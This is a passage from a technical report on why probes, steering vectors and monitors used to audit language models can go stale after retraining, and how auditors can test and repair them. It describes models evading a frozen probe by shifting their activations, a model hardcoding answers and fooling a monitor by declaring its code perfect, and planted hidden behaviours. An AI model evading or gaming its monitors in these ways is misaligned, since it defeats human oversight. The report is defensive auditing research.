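The monitor can work even if the directions no longer cause the traits, but new training has to move the activations much as the calibration runs did. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.93) but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the old threshold. On Qwen2.5-14B, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and one recalibrated on that model missed 16%.

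The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. This is probably because it measures change from the starting point, so a small shift means only that the model is still close to its earlier state.

### Interpreting a null result

Suppose an auditor has a steering vector for sycophancy. Adding it to the old checkpoint raised the share of answers that agree with a user's false claim from 5% to 60%, but adding it to the new checkpoint leaves the share at 5%. The new model may have lost the behaviour, but it could also now represent sycophancy in a different direction, or the vector may need a different strength or layer.

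The easiest follow-up is to rerun the same code, prompts and vector on the old checkpoint. If the share no longer rises to 60% on that checkpoint either, something in the set-up has changed. The prompt format is especially worth checking. When Sinii and colleagues applied the same base-model vectors to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a different chat template, the gain fell from 13.7 points to about zero.

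Next, the auditor can vary the steering strength and layer on the new checkpoint. Each module rescales the activation before using it, so if retraining doubles the length of the activations, the old vector has roughly half its former effect. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues set the strength separately for each input, adding just enough of the vector to bring the activation's component along it to the average for prompts that contain the instruction. That average also comes from a particular checkpoint, so an auditor would have to measure it again after retraining.

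The choice of layer can matter just as much. Sinii and colleagues trained single steering vectors at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors at layers 22 and 25 brought the model's score to about 36 and 38, but vectors at layers 23 and 24 brought it to only 21. The researchers traced the lower scores to a normalisation step in layer 25.

The sweep needs controls, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared a steering vector with a random vector of about the same length. The steering vector was the mean activation of an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B minus that of the base model. Adding it to the base model raised the rate of giving in to a misleading cue on 120 test questions from 18% to 87% or 88%, depending on the layer. With the random vector, the rate was 17% to 18%. In an earlier run, doubling or tripling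 the strength never increased the effect, and tripling it made the model less accurate at every layer. An auditor should therefore stop raising the strength once ordinary accuracy falls.

If no setting works, the auditor can refit the vector, using the same contrasting prompts on the new checkpoint. System prompts that ask for the trait and its opposite are useful here, because they don't require the model to show the behaviour on its own. The results then point to different explanations:

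| Old vector on the old checkpoint | Old vector on the new checkpoint, other strengths and layers | Refit vector on the new checkpoint | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Not yet informative | Not yet informative | Fault in the set-up |
| Works | Works at some setting | Works | Wrong strength or layer |
| Works | No effect | Works | Stale vector |
| Works | No effect | No effect | Behaviour absent, or this method can't elicit it |

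The last row remains ambiguous because a refit vector can fail even on a model that hasn't changed. Cao and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat answer malicious questions. Vectors built in two standard ways from contrasting examples left its compliance at 0%, while their optimised vector raised it to 73%. To tell whether the behaviour is absent or the method is too weak, the auditor needs a positive control. One option is to fine-tune a copy of the new checkpoint to be sycophantic only in certain situations, then test whether the refit vector makes it sycophantic in others. If the vector works on the copy but not on the checkpoint itself, it becomes more plausible that the checkpoint lacks the behaviour.

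A positive result from the refit vector shows that the later layers can produce sycophancy when steered, but not that the model tends towards it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, the base model rarely gave in to cues until the researchers added the vector. The auditor can compare the steering strength required with the strength needed for the same effect in a model known not to be sycophantic.

Suppression gives a null result when the model behaves equally well before and after the auditor subtracts the direction for test awareness. The auditor should then check whether awareness fell, for example by counting how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning or by asking it whether the conversation is real. If these measures show no drop, the null result is not evidence of how the model acts when it believes nobody is testing it. If they do show a drop, the model may only have stopped mentioning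 the test. A copy trained to misbehave only in conversations it takes to be real can help settle this, because successful suppression should make that copy misbehave during the test.

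## How can an out-of-date tool produce a clean audit?

A clean audit is evidence that a model lacks a problem only if the tools would probably raise an alarm if the problem were there. If retraining lowers that probability, the tools raise fewer alarms whatever the model does, and the audit results look better. The tools' output may not reveal this change. Shire and Kim cite a simulation by Sahoo and colleagues in which a toxicity classifier's AUROC fell to chance as its inputs drifted, while its confidence stayed high.

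### What one clean reading is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a retrained model gives deceptive answers to a certain kind of question. The auditor asks one such question and runs a deception probe on the answer. Let s be the probability that the probe fires if the model has the problem, and f the probability that it fires if the model doesn't. A clean reading, in which the probe doesn't fire, favours "no problem" by a likelihood ratio of

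(1 − f) / (1 − s).

The toy probe from the earlier translation example had s = 75% and f = 1%. Its ratio is 0.99/0.25, or about 4 to 1. The auditor started with odds of 9 to 1 against a problem. A clean reading raises them to about 36 to 1, so the chance of a problem falls from 10% to 2.7%.

After retraining lowered every score by one standard deviation, the same probe had s = 37% and f = 0.04%. The ratio fell to 1.6, so a clean reading now leaves a 6.5% chance of a problem, but an auditor who still assumes the old rates will report 2.7%. The drop in false alarms may also look like an improvement. These figures are illustrative, but one of the public updates that Shire and Kim tested did make a frozen threshold fail open.

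An auditor can make up for this kind of weakness with more testing, but only if they know the probe has become weaker. If the readings are independent, their ratios multiply, so three clean readings from the shifted probe provide about as much evidence as one from the original (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 4).

### When the tool may not fire at all

Extra readings help much less if retraining may have left the tool unable to fire. Let q be the probability of that. The fault would affect every reading, so the readings are no longer independent evidence. The probability of getting n clean readings in a row is

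q + (1 − q)(1 − s)ⁿ if the model has the problem, and

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ if it doesn't.

The first can't fall below q and the second can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/q. If there is a 10% chance that the tool is dead, the ratio can't exceed 10 to 1, so no number of clean readings can lower a 10% prior below 1.1%. The table uses the original probe's rates, s = 75% and f = 1%.

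| Clean readings | Ratio if the tool certainly works | Ratio with a 10% chance of a dead tool | Chance of a problem with a 10% chance of a dead tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 974 | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | About 950,000 | 9.1 | 1.2% |
| 100 | More than 10⁵⁹ | 4.3 | 2.5% |
| 500 | More than 10²⁹⁸ | 1.1 | 9.5% |

After about five clean readings, each additional one weakens the evidence. A working probe with a 1% false-positive rate should eventually raise a false alarm, and the chance of 500 readings without one is below 1%. After 500 clean readings, the tool has about a 95% chance of having stopped working, and the auditor's estimate is nearly back to the 10% prior.

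*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in police identity parades. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of parades are biased, so each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

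Strictly, the q that sets the limit is the probability that the tool is broken *if the model has the problem*. This probability may be higher than the tool's overall failure rate, because the training that caused the problem may also have broken the tool.

Duan's data suggest that q can be too large to ignore. After fine-tuning, 43% of the personal-data cells fell below the 0.70 cutoff for a usable probe, while none of the refusal cells did. If every probe below the cutoff were dead, clean readings for personal data could never favour "no problem" by more than 2.3 to 1. That limit is too pessimistic, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 still fires sometimes. Even so, getting the tool to fire on a known positive case in the new checkpoint can lower q much more than collecting more clean readings.

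### Three explanations for fewer alarms

Suppose a frozen probe flagged 20% of a model's replies as harmful before retraining and flags 1% afterwards. The model may have stopped giving harmful replies, or it may still give them and the probe misses them because of drift or erasure.

| Explanation | Frozen probe on the new replies | Refit probe on labelled examples | Refit probe on the new replies | Behavioural tests |
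|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour gone | Few alarms | Usually separates the classes | Few alarms | Few harmful replies |
| Drift | Few alarms | Separates the classes | Many alarms | Harmful replies continue |
| Erasure, behaviour persists | Few alarms | Near chance | Uninformative | Harmful replies continue |

The frozen probe gives the same result in all three cases. A refit probe's AUROC on labelled examples can't show whether the behaviour has gone, because a model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless replies without giving harmful ones. To find out what the model now does, the auditor has to run the refit probe on the model's own replies or test the behaviour directly.

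If a model behaves badly only in situations that nobody thought to test, behavioural tests will wrongly point to the first row. Refitting is also difficult if the new model gives no harmful replies during testing, because the labelled examples then have to come from somewhere else, and the model may process another model's text differently from its own.

The first explanation doesn't apply to probes that classify the user's prompt. Retraining the model can't make a fixed set of harmful requests harmless, so if a probe flags fewer of them than before, it has become worse at detecting them.

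Drift seems to be the most common cause of a weaker probe after ordinary fine-tuning, given how much performance Duan recovered by refitting. But retraining can also reduce a behaviour while making the tool worse at detecting it. The drop in alarms then makes the model look more improved than it is.

### Harmful replies that a frozen probe stopped flagging

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives a clear example of drift in models that were still misbehaving. The researchers started with two models that answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which its developer had not trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed. They fitted a linear probe to 750 harmful and 750 benign replies, with its boundary at a score of zero.

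They then trained an adapter for 50 steps, using the probe as the only guide to harmfulness. At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts. The loss for each token in its replies was

max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's score. This reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second loss term discouraged changes in how the model answered ordinary instructions.

Even after the loss from a frozen probe reached zero, both models still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on 100 test prompts, whichever type of probe was used. The scores come from StrongREJECT, which rates how much a reply helps with a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, so checking the models' usefulness wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

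The probe scores for harmful and benign replies had fallen together. The researchers plotted the Llama model's activations over the first five training steps, and all of them shifted across the probe's boundary until the probe flagged no harmful replies. Linear probes refitted to the trained models had an AUROC of 0.88 for Mistral, the same as before training, and 0.90 for Llama, up from 0.89.

An auditor who relied on the original probe would have recorded a clean result for a model that still helped with harmful requests. The scores of benign replies had also fallen, so comparing them before and after training would have revealed the shift.

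Ordinary retraining doesn't target a probe's score in this way, so the result doesn't indicate how often frozen probes fail in practice.

### Updating the probe along with the model

When the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step, the models became much less harmful. For each update, they ran the original labelled replies through the current model and trained the probe further on the new activations. The probe's direction turned by as much as 90° over the run. A uniform shift of the activations no longer helped for long, because the probe's boundary moved with them.

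The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score on 100 prompts rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

After this training, refit linear probes had an AUROC of 0.87 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama. The values were almost the same after training against the frozen probe, even though harmful behaviour persisted after one kind of training and fell sharply after the other. An auditor who had only the refit probes' AUROC could not have told the two outcomes apart.

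The improvement in harmfulness also needs scrutiny, because at most 1% of replies at the checkpoints the researchers selected were explicit refusals, and many were broken text, particularly from Mistral. The Llama model often reinterpreted requests, for example by answering a question about bombs with a recipe. On one such reply, a refit probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it may have been responding partly to the topic.

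The refit honesty probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the same kind of data the researchers had used to fit them. On MASK, the AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. A clean reading from these probes would therefore have been fairly weak evidence of honesty on MASK, even for the original model.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because models may learn to evade the tools that auditors depend on. The frozen-probe result supports this concern. The researchers argue that their results with updated probes are evidence against an absolute ban, but they leave open whether the method would still work under stronger optimisation.

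### How the probe's score enters training

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found that a frozen probe can guide training and still work well afterwards. They had Gemma-3-1B, a model without alignment training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they repeated this with a text-only classifier instead of the probe.

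Before training, the model gave toxic replies to 23% of test comments. The table shows the results after training, with AUROC for three groups of probes: those used to choose the replies, held-out probes fitted before training but not used in it, and refit probes.

| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies | Probes that chose the replies | Held-out probes | Refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
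| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the features the probe uses. This explanation is incomplete, since in all three versions the model learns only from pairs of texts. A simpler contributing factor may be that the probe scored the replies once, before training began, so the model would not have been rewarded for later moving its activations across the probe's boundary.

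In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model on toxic comments and added the frozen probe's score to the loss, much as in the harmfulness study. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% when the model was trained without the probe. The frozen probe's AUROC was 0.942, down from 0.974 on the model trained without it. Refit probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the training lowered the probe's scores but mostly kept their order, in which case resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

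They ran each condition with only one seed and describe the results as noisy. Toxicity is also easy to detect in text, so the findings may not carry over to deception.

### Monitors that training never used

Keeping some tools out of training and using them only for the audit may not keep them reliable, as Wehner and Fritz's results with the text classifier suggest. No probe was used in that training, yet the held-out probes ended up with a lower AUROC than in the runs that did use probes. Refit probes did worse still, although 11% of the replies remained toxic. This resembles partial erasure with the behaviour still present.

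Preliminary experiments with Qwen3-8B suggest that held-out monitors can fail even when drift is impossible. Researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding problems it could cheat on by hardcoding the expected answers. They reduced the reward whenever a monitor flagged a solution as suspicious. The monitor was another language model in some runs and a linear probe in others.

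The probes in these experiments always read the activations of the original, frozen model as it processed the trained model's text. Because the frozen model's representations stayed fixed, any decline in the probes' performance had to come from changes in what the trained model wrote. Training against a weak language-model monitor still sometimes made the held-out probes worse at telling cheating from honest solutions. Training against a probe could also make the language-model monitors worse.

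The failures took two forms. Sometimes cheating received lower suspicion scores but still ranked above honest work, so a new threshold could have fixed the monitor. In other runs, the ranking got worse. One model learned to declare repeatedly that its code was perfect, which fooled the weak monitor it was training against. A stronger held-out monitor began to rate honest solutions as suspicious too, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. This second monitor's failure would cause false alarms rather than a clean audit.

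These results all come from one starting model and one type of task, their error bars are wide, and some monitors improved. Even so, they mean that keeping a tool out of training isn't enough to show that it still works.

### Retraining until the alarms stop

A team can also end up with stale tools without ever using their scores in a loss. Suppose it retrains a model, runs its frozen tools, and tries again with different data or settings whenever one of them fires. Let a be the chance that an attempt removes the problem, and b the chance that it leaves the problem in place but makes the tools miss it. If the tools otherwise make no errors, the team stops at the first attempt of either kind. The chance that the model it keeps still has the problem is

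b / (a + b).

If a team retrains a model until its audit is clean, the result depends on the chance that each attempt removes the problem (a) and the chance that it only hides the problem from the audit tool (b). With a = 10% and b = 5%, only one attempt in 20 hides the problem, but the model the team keeps has a hidden problem a third of the time. If the problem is harder to remove, with a = 1%, the figure is 83%. Keeping only a model that passes the audit favors attempts that leave the tool unable to detect the problem, which can happen when retraining makes the tool out of date.

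Discarding models that fail a test is still safer than training on the test's score. If the attempts are independent and a and b are known, a clean result is as strong evidence on the tenth attempt as on the first. Training on the score moves the weights towards whatever change lowers it most easily. In the frozen-probe study, that change was a shift of all the activations.

However, real attempts are rarely independent. If each one continues from the last checkpoint, the activations may move further with each attempt from those the tools were fitted on, which raises b. If the team keeps whichever settings produced fewer alarms, its search starts to resemble training against the tools.

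A team doesn't know in advance how hard a problem is to remove, and repeated failures also suggest that it is hard. Suppose b, the chance that an attempt only hides the problem from the tool, is 5%, and a, the chance that it removes the problem, is equally likely to be 30% or 1%. If the first attempt produces a clean result, the chance of a hidden problem is 24%. If ten attempts fail and the eleventh is clean, the chance is 75%.

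Refitting the tools after every attempt lowers b, because drift can no longer hide the problem, though erasure still can. The team should also record the number of attempts, so that readers of the final clean audit can take the earlier failures into account.

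## What should a transfer test across checkpoints measure?

A transfer test uses labelled examples to measure how often the tool flags a problem when it is present and how often it flags one when it is absent. It measures both rates on the new checkpoint and, for comparison, on the old one. Both rates affect how strongly a clean result suggests that the problem is absent.

The auditor should decide in advance how much change makes a tool stale, because different criteria can lead to opposite conclusions. Under Duan's criteria, a tool is stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. None of the 18 main comparisons in Shire and Kim's study would have met either criterion, but in 11 of them the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold had at least doubled or at least halved.

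### Steps for a probe

1. Fix the prompts and their format, and run them through both checkpoints. Rerun the old checkpoint even if its score is on file, so that a change in software doesn't look like an effect of retraining.
2. Apply the frozen probe with every stored part unchanged, including the means and standard deviations. Recomputing those on the new activations is already a repair.
3. Measure AUROC, and the true-positive and false-positive rates at the frozen threshold, on examples that played no part in fitting the probe or setting the threshold.
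4. Fit a refit probe on the new checkpoint with the old training prompts and the old recipe, and score it on the same test examples. Its score is the ceiling for that layer and that training set.
5. Train a text-only classifier on the same prompts and score it the same way.
6. Repeat the measurements on recent examples from the setting that the audit is about.

When the new release has its own chat template, the auditor has to choose a prompt format. Tsatsos gave every model raw text, so that a base model and its successors received identical tokens. This isolates the effect of the new weights but runs chat models outside their usual format. Shire and Kim used each model's own template in the second phase of their study, which is closer to deployment but doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from that of the template. In three of their updates the template changed the input, and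 their verdict on whether the frozen threshold still worked changed for all three when the probe used the last token of the prompt instead of the average over the user's message. The layer was also chosen afresh, so the token position may not fully explain the change. An auditor can test with identical tokens first and then with the deployed format.

Differences in hardware seem to matter much less. Shire and Kim ran one checkpoint on two types of GPU. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by at most about 0.3% of its value.

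Each group of near-duplicate prompts should stay on one side of the train-test split, because the refit probe's score will be too high if its training set contains near-copies of the test prompts. The text-only classifier shows how much of the probe's apparent stability could come from the words alone, as it might for one of Tsatsos's probes.

Test prompts can also leak into the new checkpoint's training data. Before fine-tuning a model on a public set of conversations, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples whose prompt appeared in their test files. They later found 763 test items in other turns of the conversations they had kept. An outside auditor usually can't search the training data, which is a good reason to keep some test prompts private.

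### Sample sizes

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ at the usual 5% significance level. If the two checkpoints get separate random samples, each needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

examples, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For a fall in sensitivity from 75% to 65%, this is 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325 positives per checkpoint.

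Scoring the same examples on both checkpoints usually requires fewer examples than scoring a different set on each, because most examples get the same verdict both times. The term in square brackets becomes ψ − δ², where ψ is the share of examples whose verdict changes. If 15% of the positives stop triggering an alarm and another 5% start triggering one, then ψ = 0.20 and about 150 positives are enough.

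| Change to detect | Separate samples, per checkpoint | Same examples scored twice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 75% to 65% | 325 positives | 150, if 15% lose an alarm and 5% gain one |
| False-positive rate rises from 1% to 2% | 2,300 negatives | 1,600, if 1.5% gain an alarm and 0.5% lose one |
| Effect of a steering vector falls from 60% to 40% | 95 prompts | 50, if 25% stop responding and 5% start |

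These are approximations and best treated as minimums. They also assume independent examples. If the positives come in groups of five rewordings, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the auditor needs three times as many.

Low false-positive rates are hard to estimate precisely. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 benign prompts give about 10 alarms, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.3%. Even before any retraining, a threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts may flag 0.5% or 1.7% of all such prompts, so the old checkpoint's rate has to be measured on fresh prompts rather than assumed to be 1%. Shire and Kim dealt with this by dividing their benign prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 different ways and averaging the results.

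An overall figure can also hide the loss of one category. Shire and Kim trained updates designed to make a probe miss one kind of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either an AUROC check or a check on benign scores. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 held-back, labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all three, although they devised this check after seeing the attack's results. Sets that small can miss accidental damage. With 50 harmful prompts in each of two separate samples, sensitivity would have to fall from 75% to about 49% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

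### Why activation similarity is a poor substitute

General similarity measures can miss changes that affect a linear probe, because they combine changes in many directions and the probe uses only one. Comparing the two checkpoints' activations directly is therefore a poor substitute for a test with labels, although it would take less work. Tsatsos found no clear relation between rotation angle and lost AUROC, and Chopra found large changes in dictionary features where activations had a cosine of 0.96. When Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity index (centred kernel alignment, where 1 is a perfect match) was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

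Tests for any shift in the distribution of scores tend to flag harmless changes, because with enough data they detect shifts too small to matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, flagged 97% of the cases in which an update had damaged the operating point of Shire and Kim's probe, but also 46% of the undamaged ones. Using stored benign prompts to estimate the probe's false-positive rate at its threshold worked better, but benign prompts can't show whether the probe still catches harmful ones.

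### Dictionaries and steering directions

For a sparse dictionary, the auditor measures reconstruction at both checkpoints on the text the audit will use, then examines the few features the audit depends on. For each feature, a reader takes a random sample of the texts on which it fires, including weak firings, and judges whether the label fits, without knowing which checkpoint each text came from. If the label fits all 60 texts in a sample, the share of wrong firings is at most about 5%, at 95% confidence. An audit that relies on 20 features needs 60 judgements per feature at each checkpoint, or 2,400 in total. That takes a few days, but nobody could check a whole dictionary this way.

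This sample covers only the texts on which the feature fires. Measuring sensitivity, or how often the feature still fires when it should, takes about as many labelled positives as it does for a probe. The auditor should also repeat the original search for relevant features, because the base and chat models' lists of features for harmful instructions overlapped little in Galichin and colleagues' study.

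For a steering direction, the test should measure a behaviour that the vector clearly produced in the old checkpoint, or suppressed if the audit uses it for suppression. The auditor applies the vector to the new checkpoint with the same prompts, layer and strength, alongside a random-vector control. A few prompts are enough to confirm a large effect, but showing that the effect has weakened takes more prompts.

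### Labels that have to be made again

The hardest part of the test is finding positive controls. The auditor can reuse controls whose label describes the prompt, but a label such as "the model lied here" describes what one checkpoint did. The new checkpoint may answer the same question truthfully, so the auditor has to collect and label new answers.

Running the old checkpoint's lies through the new checkpoint is a useful extra test because it holds the text fixed, but the new checkpoint may process those lies differently from its own.

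Labels for deception are difficult to make even once. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways they fail. An early version of one test asked questions about dangerous biology and warned the model that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon. The test was meant to count it as deception if the model gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which is hard to call deceptive. Smith and colleagues warn that a test designed for one model needs manual checks before anyone uses it on another. The same checks seem warranted for a new checkpoint of the same model.

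Role-play causes a related problem. The honesty benchmark MASK puts models in invented situations, such as guarding a secret facility, and counts false statements made there as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer models mostly found them implausible. Retraining could also change how plausible a model finds a prompt, so the same prompt might produce a real attempt to mislead at one checkpoint and role-play at the next, and both would get the same label.

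A lie also has to contradict what the model believes, and beliefs can change during training, as they did in Nutter and colleagues' models. The auditor therefore has to ask the new checkpoint what it believes in a neutral setting before labelling any of its statements as lies. The model's written reasoning can settle some cases, such as when it states a plan to deceive. But if the auditor relies on that reasoning for labels, any deception the model doesn't write out will be labelled honest. If retraining shortens the reasoning, fewer responses may be labelled deceptive even if the model deceives just as often.

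Rare behaviours require a lot of labelling. If 1% of replies are deceptive, finding 325 deceptive replies means labelling about 32,500. Labelling only the replies that the probe flags would not reveal the deceptive ones it misses. Suppose a checkpoint writes 100,000 replies, the probe flags 1,000 of them, and labellers confirm 300 as deceptive. They also label 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged replies and find two more deceptive ones. This suggests that the probe missed about 200 in total, for a sensitivity of 60%. But an estimate based on two cases is very imprecise. The number missed could be anywhere from about 24 to 715, which puts sensitivity between 30% and 93%.

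### Models with a planted flaw

When natural positives are this scarce, an auditor can train a copy of the new checkpoint to have a known flaw, creating what researchers call a model organism. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a collection of model organisms with hidden behaviours, such as promoting themselves or writing code that passes only the given tests. It argues that a good test model must not readily reveal its hidden behaviour when asked directly, because a model that does is easy to catch and poorly represents one that conceals something.

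The auditor should first confirm that the copy has the flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models using criteria fixed in advance. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model (the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference had to exceed 20 percentage points). Only seven passed, so a tool that flags nothing in one of the other six may be correct.

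Planting a flaw in a copy of the model also retrains it, so the copy is effectively a third checkpoint. If a tool misses the planted flaw, the planting itself may have stopped the tool from working. This could be one reason Nutter and colleagues' truth probes did worse after direct training. To check, the auditor can train a second copy for equally long on similar data without the flaw, then run the ordinary labelled prompts through both copies.

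Grafting does less damage, and because the adapter comes from the base model, it fits any later checkpoint from that base. Nutter and colleagues found that the benefit held after each of OLMo 3's post-training stages. An auditor could therefore plant the same flaw in the old and new checkpoints, though it may be weaker than one trained in directly. On a 100-point scale for how strongly Llama-3.3-70B showed the planted behaviours, the grafted models averaged 42.5 and the directly trained ones 74.6, compared with 27.2 for the unmodified model.

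Whether a tool finds a planted flaw depends heavily on the training method used to plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. They tried several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right quirk 41% of the time in these models, but only 16% in models that had learned the quirk from another model's replies. Working the quirk into the developer's normal preference tuning, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, also tended to make it harder to find.

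These models had about a billion parameters, and most of the tools compared them with an unmodified version, so the percentages don't apply to frozen probes on large models. Still, no single planted flaw can represent all the others, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models built in many different ways.

A damaged copy can mislead in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared 19 of Szablewski's models and found that a simple tool that translates activations into words recovered the quirk better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). They recommend checking a copy's knowledge, conversation and reasoning style as well as its quirk. They also suggest averaging its weights with the original model's, which limits the damage but can weaken the quirk.

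A tool's failure to detect a planted flaw is therefore more informative than a detection. If the copy reliably shows the flaw and the tool still works on the flawless copy, a miss is strong evidence that the tool can't be relied on for flaws of that kind. A detection shows that the tool hasn't stopped working entirely on this checkpoint, which rules out the worst explanation for a clean audit, but it gives only a loose estimate of how often the tool would catch a natural flaw. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. That could be a simple reflex, and a probe that detects it might miss a model that lies because of what it expects the lie to achieve.

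The sample size that matters here is the number of models. Testing a tool with thousands of prompts on one flawed copy gives a precise measure of how well it detects that copy's flaw, but very little information about other flaws. If a tool catches 8 of 10 independently built copies, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar copies runs from 44% to 97%, and that interval may not apply to natural flaws.

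### Separating new data from new weights

A tool can pass a checkpoint test and still fail in an audit because the test data don't resemble the audit data. Tsatsos set each base-model probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. At those thresholds, and without any retraining, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes' AUROC on XSTest barely changed between checkpoints, so a transfer test on XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem.

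To separate the two causes, the auditor scores old and new data on both checkpoints. The sensitivities here are invented:

| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 90% | 88% |
| Recent examples from the audit's setting | 30% | 27% |

Someone who looks only at the top row will conclude that the probe is fine. Comparing only the 90% on file with the 27% measured today would lead them to blame retraining for the whole 63-point loss, when 60 of those points come from the data. Refitting the probe on the old prompts would do little good, because it lacks training examples like the recent ones.

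The bottom-left figure is the most likely to be missing, because it requires running new examples through a model that is no longer in use. Developers would have to keep the old weights and let auditors run them for as long as anyone relies on tools built on those weights.

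## What does recalibration cost, and which repairs work?

When a transfer test shows that a tool no longer works on the new checkpoint, the auditor can try to repair it, but some repairs take far more work than others. Re-setting a probe's threshold means running about 1,000 stored prompts through the new model, or 50,000 tokens if prompts average 50 tokens each. Training a new sparse dictionary can take 800 million tokens, 16,000 times as many, not counting the work of labelling its features. The table starts with the repair that takes the least work.

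| Repair | What the auditor needs | What it restores | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Benign prompts like those that set the old one | False-positive rate | Ranking |
| Realign the activations | Unlabelled prompts run through both checkpoints | Ranking lost to drift | Erased information; often the false-positive rate |
| Refit the probe | Labelled prompts | Ranking, as far as the new activations allow | Erased information; the old threshold |
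| Fine-tune the dictionary | Millions of new activations | Reconstruction | Labels of features that have changed |
| Train a new dictionary and label it | Hundreds of millions of activations, and a reader for every feature | Reconstruction and labels | Concepts that the new dictionary also misses |

### Re-setting the threshold

The auditor scores the stored benign prompts on the new checkpoint with the frozen probe, then changes only T, picking a new value that at most 1% of those prompts reach. In the earlier example where all scores fell by 1, T moves from 2.33 to 1.33, which brings the true-positive rate back to 75% and the false-positive rate to 1%. In the example with a 30° rotation, resetting T changes nothing because the false-positive rate was already 1%, so the true-positive rate stays at 61%.

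Shire and Kim tried this on the nine comparisons in the first phase of their study, most of them between a base model and its chat version. The average false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times its target with stored benign prompts, and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh prompts from the same source.

The probes then caught 35% to 72% of harmful prompts, which in most comparisons was about as many as before the update or more. The exception was the comparison between Mistral-7B and its first instruction-tuned version, where detection fell from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on another, although AUROC dropped by only 0.006 and 0.004, respectively. Re-setting the threshold can't recover those detections without allowing more false alarms.

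The auditor needs the text of the benign prompts, not just their old scores, because the new checkpoint may process them differently. The prompts must also resemble those that set the original threshold. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission in which the false-positive rate stayed off target when the benign inputs came from a different population. Including harmful prompts in the set is even worse. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 benign prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, the recalibrated probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Those ten filled the 1% of the set allowed above the threshold, so the threshold rose above the score of every benign prompt.

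Recalibrating on live traffic instead of stored prompts is risky. One method keeps the share of traffic that the probe flags constant across the update. It worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the probe still flagged the same share of traffic, so detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

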